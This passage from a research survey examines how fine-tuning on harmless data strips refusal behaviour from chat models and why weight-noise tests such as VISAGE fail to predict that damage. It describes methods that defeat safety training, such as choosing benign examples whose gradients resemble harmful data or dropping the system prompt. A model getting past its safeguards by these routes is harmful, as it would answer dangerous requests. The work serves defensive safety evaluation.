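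## Safety behaviour under harmless fine-tuning

Refusal of harmful requests is the hardest case for the noise proposal, because it can survive a lot of random noise and then disappear after a few steps of ordinary training. Chat models learn to refuse in a late stage of training, often called alignment. Users who fine-tune a model on recipes or customer emails seldom include refusals in their data, so the fine-tuning loss does little to preserve them.

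### Harmless data and harmful answers

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and measured the share with the worst rating. One pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. (Chen and colleagues mistakenly attribute the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures to Llama-2-7B.) Fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction dataset, did slightly less damage to both models. The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain the result. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

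Newer models are no more robust to harmless fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models with five passes over only 100 random Alpaca examples. They also tested versions that were first given extra safety training on about 10,000 examples of refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
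|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 |
| The same, with extra safety training | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| The same, with extra safety training | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7 → 68.7 |

The Qwen model with extra safety training had a perfect safety score of 0% before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored worse than the Qwen model without that training.

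General benchmarks can miss this damage. That Qwen model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.5%, while its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, barely changed, from 85.6 to 85.9. The effect of training on harmful data can be even more selective. Chen and colleagues found that safety collapsed along that direction while maths, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. A noise test therefore has to include harmful requests, because general benchmarks alone cannot show whether a model is still safe.

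### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2. They moved each model's weights in random directions and gave it 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. They scaled the noise in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, so a strength of α = 0.1 means a change one-tenth as long as the weights.

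All four models kept refusing harmful requests when weak noise was added to their weights, but abruptly stopped once the noise passed a threshold. Peng and colleagues call the region of weights where the models still refuse the safety basin.

An answer counted as a successful attack if it lacked the usual refusal phrases, so gibberish counted as unsafe. LLaMA2 produced gibberish at α = 0.5 and −0.5. But at α = −0.25 it still wrote fluently and solved a simple arithmetic problem, and it complied with a request for a guide to making computer viruses. The edge of the basin therefore marks a real loss of refusals, at least in that direction. A basin also appeared when a separate safety classifier was used.

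Their VISAGE score turns these measurements into an estimate of fine-tuning risk:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S(α)), over points where S(α) < 100.

Here S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, and α is drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The result is averaged over three random directions, and a higher average is meant to indicate a model that will stay safer after fine-tuning.

If VISAGE's average leaves out the points where S(α) = 100, as the formula states, it can give the same score to basins of different widths. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and another up to α = 0.4, and each answers everything beyond its limit. Both score 100, although the second basin is four times as wide. The width is needed to determine how far fine-tuning can safely move a model. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

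The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. Removing it cut the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.11 to 20.78, with no change to the weights. Someone who downloads a model can easily leave the prompt out.

### How well VISAGE tracked later damage

Peng and colleagues compared the VISAGE score with later damage in only two of the four models, and only after training that included harmful examples. LLaMA2 scored 85.32 and Vicuna 73.26, though another table in the paper gives Vicuna 77.37 with the same default prompt. After training on harmful examples alone, LLaMA2 answered 85% to 95% of harmful requests and Vicuna 89% to 97%, depending on the number of examples.

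VISAGE put the two models in the right order, but chance alone would do so half the time. The models' attack success rates before fine-tuning, 0.2% and 2.5%, gave the same order without any noise. The difference in VISAGE was also a poor guide to the amount of damage, since both models lost nearly all their refusals.

VISAGE ranks LLaMA3-8B-instruct above LLaMA2-7B-chat, but a later experiment suggests the reverse order. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, fine-tuned both models on a news-classification dataset with some harmful examples mixed in. LLaMA3 then gave unsafe answers to 73.6% of harmful requests, compared with 17.6% for LLaMA2. They used LoRA, while Peng and colleagues trained all the weights, and the prompts may have differed too. Even so, a score meant to work without assumptions about later data should not rank two models in the wrong order when the difference between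 them is this large.

### Long noise and a short update in Qwen

VISAGE is one way to use noise, so its weaknesses don't settle whether noise bounds the damage to safety. Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough check of the bounds. They conclude with 99% confidence that, at σ = 0.01, more than 90% of random directions leave the model's AdvBench safety score unchanged. Noise of that strength moves the weights about 837 units.

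Guo and colleagues trained for five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20, which took 25 steps, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If they used AdamW, as is usual, a typical weight moved by at most about 25 × 0.00005 = 0.00125, and the whole model by at most about 105 units, an eighth of the length of the noise. Attack success still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

If the two sets of results are comparable, they refute both the equal-distance bound for safety and the fixed-noise bound with σ₀ = 0.01. The comparison is imperfect because Guo and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues, instead of AdvBench, and the two groups may have started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. But these differences would have to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points. Testing the noisy and fine-tuned models on the same requests would remove most of the doubt.

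### A narrow basin in a space of mostly safe directions

Yang and colleagues describe a much narrower basin. They subtract the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and call the difference the alignment direction. They report that a model stays safe when its weights move far along this direction, but that changes perpendicular to it "rapidly compromise model safety".

Taken literally, this contradicts the safety basin. Peng and colleagues found that random noise does not destroy safety quickly. The literal reading implies that it should, because random noise is almost exactly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, including the alignment direction.

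The conflict disappears once one looks at which perpendicular direction Yang and colleagues measured. It came from fine-tuning on harmful data. They give the largest change that each model tolerated, in relative units:

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

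The harmful direction is perpendicular to the alignment direction to within a twentieth of a degree, but so is nearly every other direction, and harm in one of them doesn't imply harm in the rest. In a model with seven billion weights, random noise has on average only one seven-billionth of its squared length along the harmful direction, so the noise can be large without moving the weights far enough in that direction to cause harm.

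Both findings can therefore be right, but "perpendicular to the alignment direction" is far too broad a description of what is dangerous. Yang and colleagues try to show that harmful updates are special by comparing them with random directions. They report that random directions have a cosine of about 0.0085 with the alignment direction, but over a whole model of this size the figure should be about 0.00001. They may have averaged over much smaller parts of the model, which would make the comparison weak evidence about the model's overall geometry.

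The AsFT method penalises the perpendicular part of each update. Most of its tests include harmful data. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 clean news-classification examples, 2.4% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe, and the penalty reduced this to 1.6%. There was little damage to prevent, which shows that some harmless fine-tuning leaves safety almost intact.

### How training can bend towards sensitive directions

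None of this explains why an ordinary dataset would move a model in a dangerous direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. (Its lead author, Max Springer, did not work on the overtraining experiments described earlier.) The paper starts with the reassuring case, in which fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction and so does only as much damage, on average, as weak noise of the same length.

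They reject this as a model of real fine-tuning, partly because of an earlier experiment in which researchers altered 3% of a model's weights. The model's refusals collapsed when the researchers chose weights that mattered for safety, but altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

Max Springer and colleagues instead assume three conditions:

1. Safety depends mainly on a small number of directions with steep curvature.
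2. The first fine-tuning step is nearly perpendicular to all of them.
3. The curvature of the new loss turns later steps towards them.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y. The safety loss is 50x², so only x matters for safety, and the new loss is −y(1 + x). Training starts at x = y = 0, where a small change in x has no effect on the new loss, so the first step only increases y. Once y is positive, increasing x also lowers the new loss, so training begins to change x too.

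After a short training time t, y is about t and x is about ½t². The safety loss is then about 12.5t⁴. At t = 0.1 it is 0.00125, and at t = 0.2 it is 0.02, so doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large. In the general result, the damage is at least about

λγ²t⁴/8,

where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions and γ measures how strongly training bends towards them. The damage can therefore look negligible for a while and then grow very quickly.

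Under this law, the equal-distance bound holds at first, because damage from noise grows only with the square of the distance and so starts out larger than damage from fine-tuning. Suppose the example had seven billion weights, with all the others irrelevant to safety. Fine-tuning would do less damage than noise of equal length until the weights had moved about 0.00002 units, and more after that. A single AdamW step can go thousands of times further, so in this example the bound would fail before the end of the first step.

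The theorem covers only an early stretch of training, with infinitely small steps, and assumes that the model starts at an optimum for safety. The damage that Max Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is so only if the third condition holds. They acknowledge that checking this condition still takes too much computation for real models.

Their experiments test other parts of the account. They estimate the curvature of safety with the Fisher information matrix, a gradient-based substitute for the Hessian, and find that a few directions dominate, as the first condition requires. They then measure how much of each fine-tuning update lies along the steep directions. When they train all the weights, this overlap is generally larger for the datasets that do more damage to safety. However, it does not identify one damaging set of Alpaca examples, and it shows no clear relationship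 with harm under LoRA. The overlap can be calculated only from a finished update, so a developer can't use it to assess a future user's run.

The fine-tuning results themselves are more useful for judging a noise test. GPT-style ratings of harmfulness again run from 1 to 5, this time from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged over 520 requests:

| Harmless fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
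|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |

The selected examples are ordinary Alpaca data whose gradients resemble those of harmful data. They raised Llama's rating by 2.59, four times as much as random examples from the same dataset did. With LoRA they had almost no effect. Which model is safer also depends on the training data. Llama stays much safer than Qwen after training on maths, but not after training on the selected examples. A noise test gives each model one score, so it can't predict these differences.

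### Flat safety geometry before fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues also use the Fisher matrix, but they follow it through training to measure how sensitive a model's refusals are to changes in each part of the network. Extra safety training reduced the largest curvature by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced the curvature further in the middle layers but increased it in the last layer. In one of that layer's matrices, the largest curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold. In a parallel experiment on science questions, it rose only about 1.2-fold.

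After harmless fine-tuning, attack success in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 69.2 percentage points without extra safety training and by 59.6 points with it. The extra training therefore reduced the damage by only 14%, although it cut the largest curvature roughly a hundredfold. Guo and colleagues didn't add noise to these models, but a weak-noise test would probably have rated the flatter one far safer, despite the small difference in damage.

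They attribute the damage to a routing failure, in which the model still detects harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. The curvature measurements are only modest evidence for this. The gradient on a refusal, and with it their Fisher matrix, shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable and grows again when fine-tuning makes it less probable. The steeper last layer could therefore be partly a result of lost refusals rather than their cause.

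They also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with those from before fine-tuning, which restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing at the first token. This result does little to show where in the network the damage occurred, because those activations feed almost directly into the scores for the next token. Replacing them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

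Safety behaviour is easy to restore, which is better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In the Llama model with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training.

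The fine-tuning method mattered as much as the starting model. With 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA left the original Llama model at 2.4%, while training all the weights brought it to 75.4%. With 5,000 examples, LoRA's figure rose to 44.8%, so LoRA delayed much of the damage but did not prevent it.

### What a developer can learn from a noise test

A noise test can show whether a model still refuses harmful requests after small random changes across its weights. If very weak noise removes the refusals, the model has a real weakness. For example, Chen and colleagues found a much smaller safety basin in a Mistral model than in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, and suggest that the Mistral model may lose its safety more easily.

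A good result under random noise is much less informative. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have wide safety basins, yet fine-tuning their instruct versions on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals. A developer therefore can't use noise to promise that a model will stay safe after fine-tuning, or to estimate an upper limit on how many harmful requests it will then answer.

The noise test's main attraction is that it avoids training, but for safety this saves very little compute. The Alpaca runs that broke these models took 25 steps, and Guo and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU. Before releasing weights, a developer could fine-tune copies on several harmless datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and test refusals with and without the system prompt. These runs wouldn't bound the damage from untested datasets either, but they would reveal failures that the noise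 test misses.

The developer could also publish refusal examples for users to include in their training data. This helps, but may not be enough. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. Users would still need to retest refusals after fine-tuning, even if their data contained nothing harmful.
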